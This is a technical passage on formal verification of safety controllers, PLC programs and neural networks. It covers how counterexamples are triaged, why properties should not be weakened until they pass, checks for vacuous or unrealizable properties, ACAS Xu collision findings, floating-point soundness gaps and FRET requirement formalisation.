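GSI, a research centre in Darmstadt, asked CERN to verify a conventional PLC program that keeps people out of areas exposed to particle beams. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes three independent teams. GSI's engineers were responsible for the requirements, one CERN team developed the program, and another verified it. *Working Together for Safer Systems*, an earlier paper on the collaboration by Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, refers instead to PLC developers at GSI. CERN helped GSI formalize the requirements,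 using forms such as state machines and tables that link causes to effects.

When the verification team found a discrepancy, it informed the requirement engineers, who looked for the cause with the developers. They then changed the requirements or the program, and the verification team checked again. The process was meant to continue until no discrepancies remained. Neither paper reports how many rounds this took, but the earlier one counts the findings for one of the programs:

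| What the team found | Number | What had to change |
|---|---|---|
| The program did what the safety engineers wanted, but the specification did not describe it correctly | 9 | The specification |
| The specification was correct, but the program had a bug | 8 | The program |
| The specification had the right meaning, but contained minor errors or left out cases | 9 | The specification |

In 18 of the 26 findings, only the specification had to change. Incomplete requirements are also the most common type of discrepancy in the 2025 paper, which draws on several CERN projects.

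Missing priorities are a typical example. One requirement turns an output on when signal A is true, and another turns it off when signal B is true. If both signals are true, the last instruction the PLC runs sets the output, so the result depends on the order in which a programmer happened to write two lines. Someone who knows the plant has to decide which requirement takes priority, or confirm that A and B can never be true together.

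Another loop was necessary because the program used built-in Siemens functions whose code is secret, so PLCverif could not analyse them. The team simulated each function, wrote a replacement and revised it until the two agreed in every simulated case. One replacement took about 100 lines of code, and the team checked it against six sequences of 25 cycles each. The proof of the whole program therefore also depends on the replacements being right in cases nobody simulated.

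For neural networks, the tool often limits which properties engineers can check. For example, nnenum could not check properties that involved both outputs of the cooling-tower network. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists the limited range of expressible properties as a challenge.

### What to do with a counterexample

A counterexample shows that the network and the property, as the verifier read them, don't match, but not which of them is wrong. In *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements*, by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2021), a failed check can mean that the design, the formal model or the requirement is wrong. The procedure below extends this idea to a neural-network controller.

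1. **Replay the counterexample on the deployed code**, as CERN did in its PLC simulator. If the program gives a different output, the likely causes are a conversion error, wrong scaling, different rounding or an approximation in the verifier. Brat and colleagues, for example, replaced functions such as sines with placeholders that could take any value, which can produce impossible counterexamples. They removed these by adding constraints. If the counterexample is a run of the closed loop, the team also has to simulate the plant with the same disturbances.

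2. **Check that it lies in the operating domain.** Each value may be in range while the combination is impossible, such as outlet water colder than the wet-bulb temperature. But a broken sensor can report an impossible combination, so the team may exclude it only if something else handles that failure.

3. **Work out what the plant would do**, using the worst disturbances that the assumptions allow. If the command can lead to the hazard, the network is at fault unless the assumptions are too pessimistic. If it can't, the property is probably too strict.

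4. **Decide what to correct**, and repeat every check that the correction affects.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of the second step. One program module passes a signal to another, whose requirement fails if the signal is true. The first module always sets the signal to false, so this counterexample can't occur in normal operation. The engineers can add a requirement that the first module sends false, verify it, and use it as an assumption for the second module. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues still recommend that modules tolerate any input value, because a hardware failure could change the signal.

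The person who decides on a correction should be someone who can judge whether it is true:

| What is wrong | Who decides | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The file, scaling or formula given to the tool | Formal-methods expert | Every query that used the same file or scaling, including those that passed |
| The network | Control engineer | Every property of the network, because its weights will change |
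| The property | Control engineer, advised by the formal-methods expert | The property, and the argument that it implies the safety requirement |
| An assumption about the plant | Control engineer and process engineers, plus the safety engineer if an equipment failure could make it false | The argument, every property that uses the assumption, and any run-time monitor based on it |
| The safety requirement | Functional safety engineer | The hazard analysis and everything derived from the requirement |

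People easily overlook the queries that passed. If the expert finds that a file scaled the temperatures wrongly, the earlier proofs that used the file are as doubtful as the counterexample.

The usual way to correct a faulty network is to retrain it, often with the counterexamples added to the training data. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues wrote in their 2023 study of the cooling-tower network that there is still no clear way to repair neural networks. Further training doesn't always help enough, as with the second network in the highway study.

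*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, includes a more automatic version of this loop, in which a program uses counterexamples to train the controller and its certificate together. The program can safely change the certificate because the verifier checks the conditions the certificate must satisfy, but it must not change the set of unsafe states, because that would change the requirement.

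### Four ways to make one counterexample disappear

The fan example shows why the team has to decide what is wrong before changing anything. With a perfect sensor and no delay, the water warms by at most 0.5 °C between samples, a command u cools it by 0.8u °C, and the limit is 30 °C. Suppose the network commands 0.5 at 29.5 °C and above. The verifier finds a counterexample at 30 °C, where the command must be at least 0.625. With a command of 0.5, the water could reach 30 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 30.1 °C.

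Someone might suggest any of these corrections:

- **Check only temperatures up to 29.9 °C.** The network passes, because a command of 0.5 is enough there. But water at 29.9 °C can reach 30.0 °C by the next sample, which is outside the range checked. The proof by induction no longer works.
- **Assume that the water warms by at most 0.4 °C.** The network passes and the induction works. This is a legitimate correction if the compressor can't produce more heat than that, and a dangerous one if somebody chose 0.4 because the network needed it.
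- **Raise the limit to 30.1 °C.** The verifier finds a new counterexample at 30.1 °C, from which the water can reach 30.2 °C. No higher limit helps, because under this network the water can keep warming by 0.1 °C per sample.
- **Retrain the network** to command at least 0.625 at 30 °C and enough at slightly lower temperatures. The requirement and the assumptions stay the same.

The control engineer can't tell from the formulas alone whether 0.4 °C is right, and needs evidence about the plant, such as the compressor's maximum power or measurements taken under full load. A month of winter measurements would not be enough.

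Sometimes the safety requirement itself is wrong. Suppose the fan runs slowly in a counterexample while the compressor is off for maintenance. The water has no source of heat, so nothing dangerous can happen, but the requirement applies whether or not the compressor is running. The safety engineer can limit the requirement to times when the compressor is running, after checking that no other equipment heats the same water and that the network responds correctly when the compressor restarts.

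### When the verifier returns "unknown" or runs out of time

An "unknown" or a timeout should count as "not proved", even if the tool has searched for hours without finding a fault.

Brat and colleagues had this problem with their conventional autopilot. Their model checker could not prove some properties within five hours, and neither could two other tools. The model checker used k-induction, which tries to show that a property that holds for k steps in a row also holds at the next one. A true property can fail this test for every k, so the team concluded that more time would probably not help.

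They succeeded by dividing the problem. For G-120, they wrote four smaller properties about three components: the logic that selects the modes, the altitude controller and the flight-path controller. They proved these four, then proved that the four together imply the larger property. Six of the 20 properties had to be divided this way, and they had to work out the division by hand.

A single network has no such components, but the formal-methods expert can divide its inputs into smaller regions and check each one. Searching for counterexamples first, with an attack or random tests, also makes sense because finding one ends the search for a proof. If neither works, the expert can try another verifier. The control engineer can also train a smaller network, or replace a whole-loop analysis with a control envelope.

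Some regions may remain undecided, as 9.7% of starting states did in the ACAS Xu study. The team should list these regions and decide what protects the plant there. For example, a monitor could hand control to a conventional back-up before the plant enters an undecided region. The safety engineer would then have to include the back-up in the risk calculation.

CORA's developers shrank the operating domain for the pole-balancing benchmark until the proof succeeded. That is not enough on a real plant, because the excluded states can still occur.

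### Weakening a property until it passes

Changing a formula takes a few minutes, while retraining and testing a network can take weeks, so a team close to a deadline will be tempted to weaken the property instead. It can raise a limit, shorten a time span, narrow the operating domain or add an assumption, then run the verifier again. After enough rounds of this, nearly any network will pass, and the proof will be correct, but only for the weakened property.

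Engineers who see a strange counterexample look for a reason it can't occur, and they usually find one. They are less likely to question a proof. Each change to the property seems reasonable at the time, but the property becomes weaker over many rounds, even if no one acts dishonestly.

The roll-hold requirement in the Lockheed Martin study passed only after the team rewrote it to match the model. Mavridou and colleagues reported the mismatch, but if a project had recorded only that the requirement was proved, readers would not have known about the fault.

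There are good reasons to let a team weaken properties, especially early on. The first version of a property often forbids safe behaviour, as the boxes for the fan's sloping condition did. In nine of the findings at GSI, the program was right and the specification was wrong. A ban on all weakening could also lead engineers to write loose properties from the start.

A change to a property is harmless, whatever the reason for it, if the changed property and its assumptions still imply the safety requirement and the assumptions are true. Using smaller boxes for the fan condition meets this test, but limiting the check to 29.9 °C does not, as the engineer discovers when repeating the induction. The team should therefore repeat that argument after every change to a property, even one that looks trivial.

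The test doesn't help when somebody changes the safety requirement itself or relies on a false assumption. In those cases, the team needs a reason for the change that would be just as good if the network had passed. For example, the team can justify assuming at most 0.4 °C of warming by citing the compressor's maximum power, but not by citing the network's failure at 0.5 °C. The timing of a change proves little, because engineers often notice genuine mistakes when they see a counterexample.

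### Records and approvals

A reviewer can judge these reasons only if the team has recorded them. Farrell and colleagues used FRET to store each requirement with the reasoning behind any changes to it. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend giving each requirement an identifier that also appears in the formulas derived from it, so that engineers can find what a change affects. In their method, FRET updates the temporal-logic formula automatically, but someone still has to export it, rerun the verification and, if necessary, revise the design.

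A log for the fan property might look like this, with invented entries:

| Version | Change | Reason | Effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Condition for water up to 30 °C | Derived from the temperature limit | First version | Control engineer approved |
| 2 | Allow for a sensor error of 0.1 °C | Sensor data sheet | Stricter | Control engineer approved |
| 3 | Apply only while the compressor runs | Counterexample during maintenance, with no other source of heat | Weaker | Safety engineer approved |
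| 4 | Reduce maximum warming from 0.5 to 0.4 °C | Network fails at 0.5 °C | Weaker | Control engineer rejected, no plant data |

The log should also identify the network file, the verifier and its version, and keep every counterexample, including those the team dismissed. After each change, the team can replay the old counterexamples in a few seconds. If a command once classified as dangerous now satisfies the property, the team should record the reason in the log.

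The formal-methods expert can approve a change alone if it provably preserves the meaning, such as replacing a formula with an equivalent one. The control engineer should approve changes to the property or the plant model, and the safety engineer should approve anything that changes the safety requirement or leaves part of the operating domain to another safeguard. People responsible for delivering the network shouldn't make the final decision to weaken its requirements. In the arrangement between CERN and GSI, the verification team reported discrepancies to the requirement engineers, who had written the requirements and knew the plant best. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues link this separation to IEC 61511's recommendation that an independent body validate critical software.

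Reviewers should compare the final property with the first approved version as well as with the version just before it. If a team lowers the assumed warming from 0.5 to 0.48, then 0.45, then 0.4 °C, each change looks small, but together they reduce the fan command required at 30 °C from 0.625 to 0.5, and the network that could let the water overheat now passes.

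## Checking that the property says what was meant

A team can approve every change to a property and still end up with one that doesn't match what the safety engineer meant. Five checks help catch this, and most of them take only minutes for a property as small as the fan condition. The first and simplest checks whether the property's condition can occur at all. The last and most important checks whether the properties together imply the safety requirement.

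### Can the condition occur?

"If the reading is above 29.9 °C, the command is at least 0.625" is true of every network if the reading can never be above 29.9 °C. Such a property holds vacuously. The expert could cause this by accidentally swapping two numbers, so that the query covers readings of at least 30.1 °C and at most 29.9 °C. No such readings exist, so the verifier returns "unsat" even for a network that never turns on the fan.

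To detect the mistake, the expert deletes the output condition and runs the query again. The verifier should now return "sat" with an example reading, which the control engineer can check. If the property covers several regions, each needs its own query, because a combined query can return "sat" when only one region contains readings and another is empty.

In a closed loop, a property's condition may be logically possible but never occur. "If the water reaches 55 °C, the compressor stops within 30 seconds" holds on every run if the fan keeps the water below 40 °C. The property is stated correctly, but the proof is no evidence that the shutdown works. To check the shutdown, the expert has to add a broken fan to the plant model or start the water at 56 °C.

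A proof can also succeed because the formula does not depend on the controller. This happened in the hot-rolling study, *From Language Models to Control Policies*, whose 174 controllers were synthesised Python programs, not neural networks. The audit tool at first reported a proof for all 174 that smaller steel grains never shorten the wait between passes. The formula compared a fixed expression with itself, so no controller could have failed. With the formula corrected, the tool proved the property for 98 controllers and left the other 76 to testing.

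When the same tool couldn't translate a line of code, it also kept old values for variables. It therefore "proved" for 63 controllers that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. One of the 63 takes 2.0 mm off a 7.00 mm slab but 0.7 mm off a 7.05 mm slab. Running the tool on a controller that obviously breaks the property would have exposed both mistakes.

### Do the properties contradict one another?

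Suppose one property requires a fan command of at least 0.625 at 30 °C, and another limits the command to 0.5 at night to reduce noise. Each is reasonable, but no command satisfies both on a 30 °C night, so the network will fail at least one of them however long the team retrains it.

A solver can find this conflict without the network if the expert asks whether every reading at every hour has a permitted command. Asking only whether all the properties can hold at some moment would miss the conflict, because they all hold on any cool afternoon. Once the solver finds the conflict, the control engineer decides which property takes priority and asks the safety engineer if that decision would weaken the temperature limit.

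### Could any controller satisfy them?

Properties can be free of contradictions and still be unrealizable. A specification is realizable only if some controller can satisfy it whatever the plant and its surroundings do within the stated assumptions. In the fan example, the water could warm by 0.9 °C between samples, which is more than the fan can remove, so no controller could guarantee the limit. The requirement still doesn't contradict itself, because the limit holds on a mild day, when the water warms more slowly.

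Whether a requirement can be met also depends on what the controller can measure. Suppose the fan must be off when the water is at 29.6 °C or below, and must run at 0.4 or more when it is at 29.8 °C or above. With a sensor error of 0.1 °C, a reading of 29.7 °C could come from water at either temperature. A controller that sees only the reading therefore can't meet the requirement, though one that knew the true temperature could.

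Pressburger, Katis and colleagues, in *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, applied this check to a NASA concept aircraft that lands on rotors and cruises on wings. The requirements are for conventional control rather than a neural network. The aircraft starts at 120 knots on its wings and must switch to rotors alone, which is allowed only at 20 knots or less. Its speed can change by at most 10 knots per time step. When the team required the switch within 10 steps, NASA's requirements tool FRET reported that this was unrealizable. Allowing 11 steps made it realizable, because slowing to 20 knots takes 10 steps and the mode changes at the next one.

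The team had to check the favourable verdicts as carefully as the unfavourable ones. An early version of the requirements was realizable, but an example run showed the aircraft switching from wings to rotors in a single step at 120 knots. The requirements specified when to change mode but did not require the aircraft to stay in its current mode otherwise, so the team added rules that did.

The team then added wind of up to 30 knots. They expected the specification to become unrealizable, since a tailwind of 30 knots should keep the ground speed above 20. FRET reported that it was realizable, and the example run showed that this was because the aircraft was flying backwards. When the team required the airspeed to be zero or more, the specification became unrealizable, even with 16 steps. With a wind limit of 20 knots, it was realizable within 13 steps, 12 to bring the airspeed to zero and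 one to change mode. The 20-knot limit is an assumption about the weather, so somebody has to make sure that the aircraft doesn't land in stronger wind.

Even if a specification is realizable, a particular network may be too small or too badly trained to meet it. Finding that a specification is unrealizable is more useful, because the control engineer then knows that retraining is pointless.

### Trying controllers whose quality is known

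The team can also check the properties on controllers it already knows are good or bad. The four simple fan controllers in this table take a few minutes to write. The third property is an invented rule for saving energy.

| Controller | Enough cooling near 30 °C | Warmer water never gets less cooling | At most 20% speed below 25 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never turns the fan on | fails | passes | passes |
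| Always runs at full speed | passes | passes | fails |
| Full speed below 25 °C, off above | fails | fails | fails |
| Off below 29 °C, full speed above | passes | passes | passes |

The last controller is crude but acceptable, and the other three are bad. Without the energy rule, the controller that always runs at full speed would pass every property, and the team would learn that a requirement is missing. If the plant's existing controller fails a property, either the property is too strict or the plant has had an unnoticed fault for years.

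The hot-rolling study includes a failure that such a test can catch. Three of the study's eleven specifications were about safety, and the tool proved those three for all 174 controllers. The best controller had no errors in the audit, yet it never finished 5 of 42 jobs that differed from those used to develop it. In one of them, it had to roll a slab from 100 mm down to 2 mm and got to 5.400015 mm. The largest pass allowed at that point was 3.4 mm, which was 0.000015 mm less than the slab still had to lose, so the code for the final pass did not apply. Another part of the code then requested a reduction of 0.5 mm, which was too small to count as a pass, and repeated the request until the simulation ended.

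The missing progress requirement would have failed even within the audited range of 5 to 15 mm. The 7.05 mm slab lies in that range, and the 0.7 mm requested there is also too small to count as a pass. The operating domain therefore doesn't fully explain the problem, although the 2 mm target lies outside the audited range.

Testing the specifications on a deliberately useless controller would have revealed the gap earlier. A controller that never requests more than 0.9 mm, and requests slightly more for thicker slabs, could satisfy all eleven specifications without rolling anything. The proposed repair, which requires at least 1 mm per pass, still doesn't require the job to finish on time, because at that minimum the job above needs 98 passes and the simulator allows 25.

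### Do the properties imply the safety requirement?

For the fan, the control engineer proved by induction that the condition on the command keeps the water at or below 30 °C. For more complicated plants, a control envelope provides the same link between a condition on the command and the safety requirement. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are the best-known case in which researchers verified properties without such a link.

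The designers wanted to replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small networks that need less than 3 MB. The program chooses a network according to the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same altitude. The network receives the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ at which the intruder appears, the intruder's relative heading ψ, and both speeds. It gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The program then selects the advisory with the lowest score.

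*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines ten properties for these networks, φ1 to φ10. In the two below, s is the "clear of conflict" score, distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians.

**φ3.** If the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict":

If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then s is not the lowest score.

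**φ2.** If the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory:

ρ ≥ 55947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60 ⇒ s is not the highest score.

The properties came from what the designers expected of the lookup table, not from the requirement that the aircraft stay apart. Katz, Barrett and colleagues wanted to show that the networks give no unnecessary turn advisories, that each region of similar situations gets a consistent advisory, and that strong turns don't appear when the aircraft are far apart in altitude. A team with a different Katz but two of the same members (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) point out in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* that a human designer chose such properties without considering the closed loop.

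The formula for φ3 covers far fewer encounters than the sentence it formalizes. Two aircraft that meet its conditions approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so at 1,800 feet they are less than a second from meeting. A strong turn moves an aircraft about 26 feet sideways in one second, but avoiding a near mid-air collision requires staying at least 500 feet apart. The networks also run only once per second, and the distance between the aircraft falls from 1,800 to 1,500 feet, the range φ3 covers, in less than a sixth of a second, so in most such encounters no network runs while φ3 applies.

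The range for ψ covers only half of the nearly head-on headings. Angles run from −π to π, so an intruder heading 1° to one side of head-on has ψ = 3.124 and falls under φ3, while one heading 1° to the other side has ψ = −3.124 and doesn't. The two situations are mirror images, but a trained network won't necessarily respond to them in the same way.

φ2 failed for a different reason. The verifier found violations in 35 of the 36 networks, and the team later decided that this was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. As written, then, φ2 rejects behaviour that its own designers accept. The odd distance of 55,947.691 feet suggests that somebody chose a round number on the network's scaled input, not a distance that matters to pilots.

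A property's scope can also change when other people reuse it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues excluded three networks from φ3. These networks are used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the intruder is about 60 seconds or more from being at the same altitude, and flying on may then be quite reasonable. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 verification competition applies φ1 to φ4 to all 45 networks, so a violation of φ3 by one of the three excluded networks is not necessarily a fault.

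The ten properties together don't imply that the aircraft stay apart. A controller could satisfy all ten while advising "clear of conflict" everywhere except in the small regions where φ3, φ4, φ5 and φ9 require something else. But if two aircraft at the same altitude fly head-on at 900 feet per second each, they never enter those regions, and the controller never advises a turn.

### Collisions in the closed loop

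The real networks also let aircraft collide. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) modelled both aircraft under ideal conditions. Speeds are constant, sensors are perfect, and the intruder flies straight. The other aircraft follows each advisory immediately, turning at 1.5° per second for a weak turn and 3° per second for a strong one. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and is unsafe if they come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude.

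Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks, which left a finite number of cases. They divided all unsafe states into 1,267,200 groups and computed, second by second, which earlier states could lead to each group. If the search reached a permitted starting state, they replayed that encounter with the original networks, without rounding. They usually found a real violation in less than a minute.

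| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Final distance (ft) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 309 | The network advised a turn as soon as the intruder was in range, but the aircraft was too slow to get away |
| 114 | 1,100 | 254 | The aircraft was clear of the intruder's path, and the network turned it back into the path |
| 964 | 1,198 | 499 | The aircraft started 75 seconds from the same altitude, and the network kept advising right turns to the end |
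| 111 | 390 | under 500 | Late in a 159-second encounter, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right |

The second encounter is the most worrying, because the two aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if both had flown straight. In the fourth, the switch came when the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. These angles are the same physical direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

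None of these encounters is a counterexample to φ1, φ2, φ3 or φ4. These properties apply only when the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the fastest aircraft in the table flew at 964. The earlier proofs that 42 networks satisfy φ3 and φ4 are still correct, but they don't cover the situations in which the aircraft collided.

The encounters show that collisions can happen in a system for which φ3 and φ4 have been proved, even with perfect sensors and obedient pilots. These networks violate φ2 and φ8, so the encounters don't show that collisions can happen in a system that satisfies all ten properties, but the imaginary controller does.

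Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, in about 32 minutes. The proof applies to the networks with the rounding step in front, not to the original networks. It also checks distances only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so a collision could happen between two checks. They describe a standard way to cover the time between checks by enlarging the sets of states, but didn't use it.

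Random simulation was much worse at finding the faults. At equal altitude, about 17 encounters per batch of 1.5 million were unsafe. When the altitude difference was shrinking, the average was 0.07 per batch, so most batches contained none.

Later work has concentrated on combining the network check with an analysis of the aircraft's motion. Teuber and colleagues (2024) did this for vertical advisories with their control envelope. They note that the original ACAS X proposal, from which these systems come, was itself unsafe. A network that imitated it faithfully would therefore have copied its faults. Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, in *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, alternate between the network verifier nnenum and Verse, which computes how the aircraft move. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* proposes properties and assumptions for a common benchmark,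 which would make results from different whole-loop tools comparable.

The 2021 study by Katz, Julian and colleagues is closer to what a safety engineer needs. They divided the inputs into cells, used a verifier to find every advisory the network could give in each cell, and assumed it would give the worst one. They used a random model of how the aircraft move to compute an upper bound on the probability of a collision. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, this bound can be used in a risk calculation, provided the random model is realistic.

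These results are for research networks, not equipment in service. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the related networks for horizontal and vertical advisories as open-source proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes.

### Does the proof cover the program that runs?

Even when the properties imply the safety requirement, the proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one on the plant, because most verifiers ignore rounding. Manino and colleagues give an example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use between layers. It computes x / (1 + |x|), which never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the result falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 when x is about 0.000003 larger. A network proved monotonic in exact arithmetic could therefore fail to be monotonic when the program runs.

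A difference of 0.00000006 is too small to affect a fan, and a small margin in the property covers it if somebody has bounded the total rounding error. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows a query to declare its numbers as exact, which makes the discrepancy with rounded arithmetic explicit but doesn't remove it.

The order of operations matters too. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Subtracting first gives 1, and so does using 64-bit numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that because of such differences, a verifier can be right about a network computed in exact arithmetic but wrong about the deployed one. They also built networks to exploit the differences. One classified 98% of test images correctly in one precision and almost none in the other. Every verifier they tested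 missed at least some of the planted behaviour.

An honestly trained controller is unlikely to change so drastically, though Szász and colleagues didn't test one. But a supplier still can't conclude that the deployed program is safe just because the verifier is sound. Szász and colleagues expect that a proof about the deployed network will have to assume a fixed precision, rounding rule and order of operations. Those assumptions are easier to meet on a PLC that runs one program in the same order every time than on a graphics processor that splits up sums differently from run to run.

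Verifying the code directly would avoid the problem, but the tools aren't ready. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 small programs that contained all or part of a neural network and whose correct verdicts were known. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest, so about one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong.

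For a controller with few possible inputs, an exhaustive test like CERN's is simpler. If the sensor reports tenths of a degree, the control engineer has to run the compiled fan program on only 253 readings, from 4.9 °C to 30.1 °C. This covers rounding, scaling and conversion errors together, as long as the program has no other inputs and no memory of earlier readings.

Code around the network can also keep a proven property from guaranteeing the requirement. In MathWorks' Simulink version of ACAS Xu, a separate block converts between metric and imperial units before the networks run. Suppose an intruder is 500 m (1,640 feet) away, which is within the range φ3 covers. If the block failed to convert the distance, the network would receive 500, which is outside that range. The proof of φ3 would still hold for the network, but it would not cover this encounter.

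In ACAS Xu, the surrounding program also has to select the right network, and the published documents differ on how. *Reluplex* lists the sixth of the nine altitude times as 40 seconds. Bak and Tran list it as 50, and the times at which their third encounter switches networks are consistent with 50. If 40 is correct, they ran the wrong network for about ten seconds of that encounter, which ended only 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit. In the other three encounters, both aircraft stay at the same constant altitude, so the discrepancy doesn't affect them.

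### A record from hazard to verdict

An assessor can catch such discrepancies only if the team has written down what it used. MathWorks' *Define and Verify AI Constituent Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, an example for its 2026 software, shows part of such a record. It turns φ1 to φ10 into 186 requirements, one for each network that a property applies to, and links each requirement to a test and its result. When a test fails, the report includes the input that caused the failure, so anyone can replay it.

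In one failed test, a network whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict" violated φ2. *Reluplex* never applied φ2 to that network. Its reason for accepting other violations, that networks tend to repeat an earlier turn, doesn't apply because there was no earlier turn. Somebody therefore has to decide whether this violation matters, and the record should contain the decision. The record should also explain that the conversion apparently reversed the sign of the scores, since the lowest score marks the best advisory in the original networks but the worst in the MathWorks example.

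Two features of the example would be risky in a real project. First, the tests read verdicts from a stored file instead of repeating the analysis, so they could report the old results for a retrained network. Second, the requirement behind the 186 entries is only that the networks satisfy the ten benchmark properties. MathWorks' *Define and Verify AI System Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* treats the complete system separately, but the record for the networks doesn't list a hazard that any of the ten properties would prevent.

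A full record for the fan could look like this, with invented entries:

| Entry | Content | Approved by |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Water above 30 °C damages the cooled equipment (hazard study, line 12) | Safety engineer |
| Safety requirement | In ventilation mode, the water stays at or below 30 °C. The target failure probability stands next to it | Safety engineer |
| Assumptions about the plant | The water starts at or below 30 °C and warms by at most 0.5 °C per sample. A command u cools it by 0.8u °C without delay. Evidence: full-load test in August | Control engineer and process engineers |
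| Assumption about the sensor | Error of at most 0.1 °C. Evidence: data sheet and yearly calibration | Control engineer |
| Condition on the controller | Command at least (m − 29.4) / 0.8 for readings m from 29.4 to 29.9 °C, and at least 0.625 above that | Control engineer |
| Argument | Proof by induction that the condition and the assumptions imply the requirement | Control engineer and an independent reviewer |
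| Property | Query file, version 3, with inputs in degrees and the scaling inside the network file | Formal-methods expert, with ranges confirmed by the control engineer |
| Checks on the property | The condition can occur, a fan that never runs fails, and the existing controller passes | Formal-methods expert and control engineer |
| Verdict | Proved, with the checksum of the network file, the verifier's version and the date | Formal-methods expert |
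| Deployed program | All 253 readings run on the PLC, with the smallest margin recorded | Control engineer |
| Not covered | Other modes, failed sensors and a broken fan, each with the safeguard that handles it | Safety engineer |

The assessor should be able to trace the steps between the hazard and the verdict in either direction. A good test is to change one entry on paper and ask what else has to change. For example, if a new sensor can be wrong by 0.2 °C, the command must start to rise at a reading of 29.3 °C. The control engineer then has to revise the condition and the argument, the formal-methods expert has to change the query and rerun it, and the old verdict no longer applies.

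## Restricted English, specification languages and language models

Several tools help translate requirements into properties, each at a different step. Vehicle helps the formal-methods expert convert values in physical units into the numbers in a verifier's query. NASA's FRET helps one step earlier, translating the control engineer's rules about modes and timing into temporal logic. Other programs derive properties from recorded behaviour when nobody has written a specification. Language models can attempt any of these steps.

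### How FRET turns a sentence into a formula

FRET accepts sentences in a restricted form of English called FRETish. Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, use this requirement for a conventional autopilot as their example:

> in roll_hold mode RollAutopilot shall always satisfy autopilot_engaged & no_other_lateral_mode

FRET splits the sentence into fields:

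| Field | Purpose | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The part of a run in which the rule applies | in roll_hold mode |
| Condition | What triggers the rule | none |
| Component | The part of the system that must obey | RollAutopilot |
| "shall" | Fixed keyword | shall |
| Timing | When the response must hold | always |
| Response | What must be true | autopilot_engaged & no_other_lateral_mode |

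Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory. FRET looks up the combination of scope, condition and timing in a stored set of patterns, each with a ready-made formula. For a rule that always applies in some mode, the formula is

H (mode → response),

where H means "at every step up to now". With the autopilot's signals inserted, it becomes

H (roll_hold → (autopilot_engaged and no_other_lateral_mode)).

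FRET also produces an equivalent future-time formula for tools that need one. Some of the stored formulas would be tedious to write by hand. For example, if the rule above also had a trigger, its formula would fill more than a dozen printed lines.

The user can then check the meaning without reading the formula. FRET displays an English explanation and a diagram in which a grey box marks the time in roll-hold mode and a green band marks where the response must hold. In the simulator, the user sets each signal at each step and sees whether the requirement holds on that run. The explanations come from the same stored pattern as the formula, so they describe what the formula requires, even if the user meant something else.

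To check a design, the user links each name in the requirement to a signal in a Simulink model. FRET generates code from the formula, and a second NASA tool, CoCoSim, attaches this code to the model and passes both to a model checker such as Kind 2. If the user links a name to the wrong signal, the tools check a correct formula against that signal. None of these automatic translations produces VNN-LIB, so an expert who wants to use a network verifier still has to write the query separately.

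FRETish looks like ordinary English, but its users have to learn what its fields mean. The rule most easily overlooked is that a missing timing field means "eventually". If an engineer writes that the protection system "shall satisfy compressor_off" when the water is hot, the requirement is met even if the compressor stops an hour later. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) list the timing of all 211 requirements they formalized in four case studies. In 66 of them, the timing was either "eventually" or missing. One of the 66 requires an engine controller to satisfy control objectives under sensor faults, but its FRETish version sets no deadline.

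### What FRET could and could not express

Mavridou and colleagues used FRET to capture 69 of the 74 requirements in the ten Lockheed Martin problems. They needed only seven of the 112 patterns FRET offered at the time, and three quarters of the formalized requirements had the simplest form, "the component shall always satisfy ...".

Only one of the five missing requirements could not be expressed in FRETish. It concerned the output after ten seconds of constant input, and FRETish had no way to require that a condition persist for a given time. Of the others, one was trivial, one concerned something outside the Simulink model, and two remained unclear even after the team asked the domain expert. FRETish also couldn't refer to a signal's previous value, so the team defined extra variables by hand in the generated code.

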